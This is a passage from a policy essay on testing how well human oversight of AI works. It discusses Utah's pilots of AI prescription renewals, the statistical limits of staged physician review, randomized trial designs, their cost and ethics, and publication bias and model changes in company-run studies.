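Two earlier pilots cover renewals of existing prescriptions and have larger stages. Doctronic's AI can renew 192 drugs, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports a similar plan for Legion Health's psychiatric refills, but physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 renewals before the pilot can advance to the next stage.

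These stages are sensible precautions, but they cover too few cases to show that a system is safe. If physicians found no serious error in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. An AI that physicians would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a one in eight chance of passing Legion's threshold of more than 98% agreement in 250 cases.

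Physicians' agreement with the AI also doesn't show that it is accurate, because a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may approve a mistake that she would not have made herself. Utah could measure this by asking physicians to choose a treatment for a random half of patients before seeing the AI's choice. If they disagreed with the AI much more often for those patients than for the others, the ordinary review would be missing problems.

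The early results from Doctronic show what data the state collects now. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Because physicians were still approving every request, the absence of incidents is stronger evidence about the physicians and the AI together than about the AI alone.

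Utah's best opportunity to learn about oversight is the change from one stage of review to the next. The state could randomly assign the next few hundred patients to have their prescriptions approved beforehand or reviewed afterwards. At present, all patients move to lighter review together, so a change in errors could also come from a new version of the AI or a different mix of patients. Serious harm from acne treatments should be too rare to measure, so the state would have to count wrong prescriptions that reached patients.

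Even 500 patients might be too few, since they would produce only 25 errors if 5% of the AI's prescriptions were wrong. Fictional patients added to the physicians' queue could supply more errors, and the same test could continue after review drops to a weekly sample. The pilot's structure seems to allow this. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, runs for 12 months, lets the parties amend the safety protocol in writing, and allows outside auditors to receive patient data without names.

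### Cost and ethics

Most of the cost of a trial comes from finding out what happened to people. Google's experiment was cheap because Chrome already reported whether users clicked past a warning. If follow-up cost $20 per patient, the clinical trial with 32,800 patients per arm would cost about $1.3 million before paying for staff or software. That is a lot for a university but little for a large AI company, or for a government about to impose a rule on thousands of hospitals. Using existing records of deaths, admissions and prescriptions would reduce the cost, as it did in Ontario.

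Felt and colleagues defended experimenting on users without asking each of them. They argued that users face the same risk whenever a company changes a warning, whether or not it measures the result. Google tested only versions that it expected to improve safety and would have stopped any that made users less careful. This is a good argument for random assignment when nobody knows which interface is safer, but it would not justify removing a crisis hotline from a chatbot to measure the effect on deaths.

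At two hospitals in the kidney-alert trial, more patients died with alerts than without them, which is a reason to take more precautions than Google did. An independent committee should be able to review the results during a trial and stop it, even if the feature seems harmless. For companion chatbots and medical advice, researchers should normally ask for consent as well.

### Secrecy and models that change

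AI companies hold most of the data these studies need. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues noted in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024) that records of real use are largely available only to the companies that provide the products. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published because of security or commercial concerns. Only one of the 16 experts in their study worked at an AI company, although the researchers had tried repeatedly to recruit more.

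Selective publication could make useless features look effective. If 40 companies each tested a warning that did nothing, one would likely find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only that company published, the only public result would be a success. Companies can prevent this by registering each trial before it starts and committing to publish the result. Kelly and colleagues recommend that the strength of a claim depend on how much outsiders can verify, which can range from the researchers' disclosure of what they did to an independent check of the data and code.

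The studies are also often small. Among those covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, the median sample was 110 people. A study of that size, split into two groups, can reliably detect a drop from 50% to about 25% in the share of errors that people accept, but it would probably miss a smaller improvement.

AI models may change during a trial, sometimes without the researchers' knowledge. Kelly and colleagues recommend using one version throughout, and some experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed that companies preserve snapshots of their models for research. Keeping the same version isn't always possible, and it could be unethical if a newer one is safer for patients. If the model has to change, researchers should update every arm on the same day and record the date. The comparison between interfaces then stays fair, although the result becomes an average over two models.

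The model tested in a long trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but users may check it less, so a warning may not have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking designs, human help would add almost nothing to the newer model's accuracy. They did not run a new experiment, so they had to assume that people would respond to the newer model's confidence as they did to the old one's.

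Companies could instead keep measuring after they release a new interface. They could leave a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old interface for several months, unless it has proved more dangerous, and choose a new group each time the model changes.
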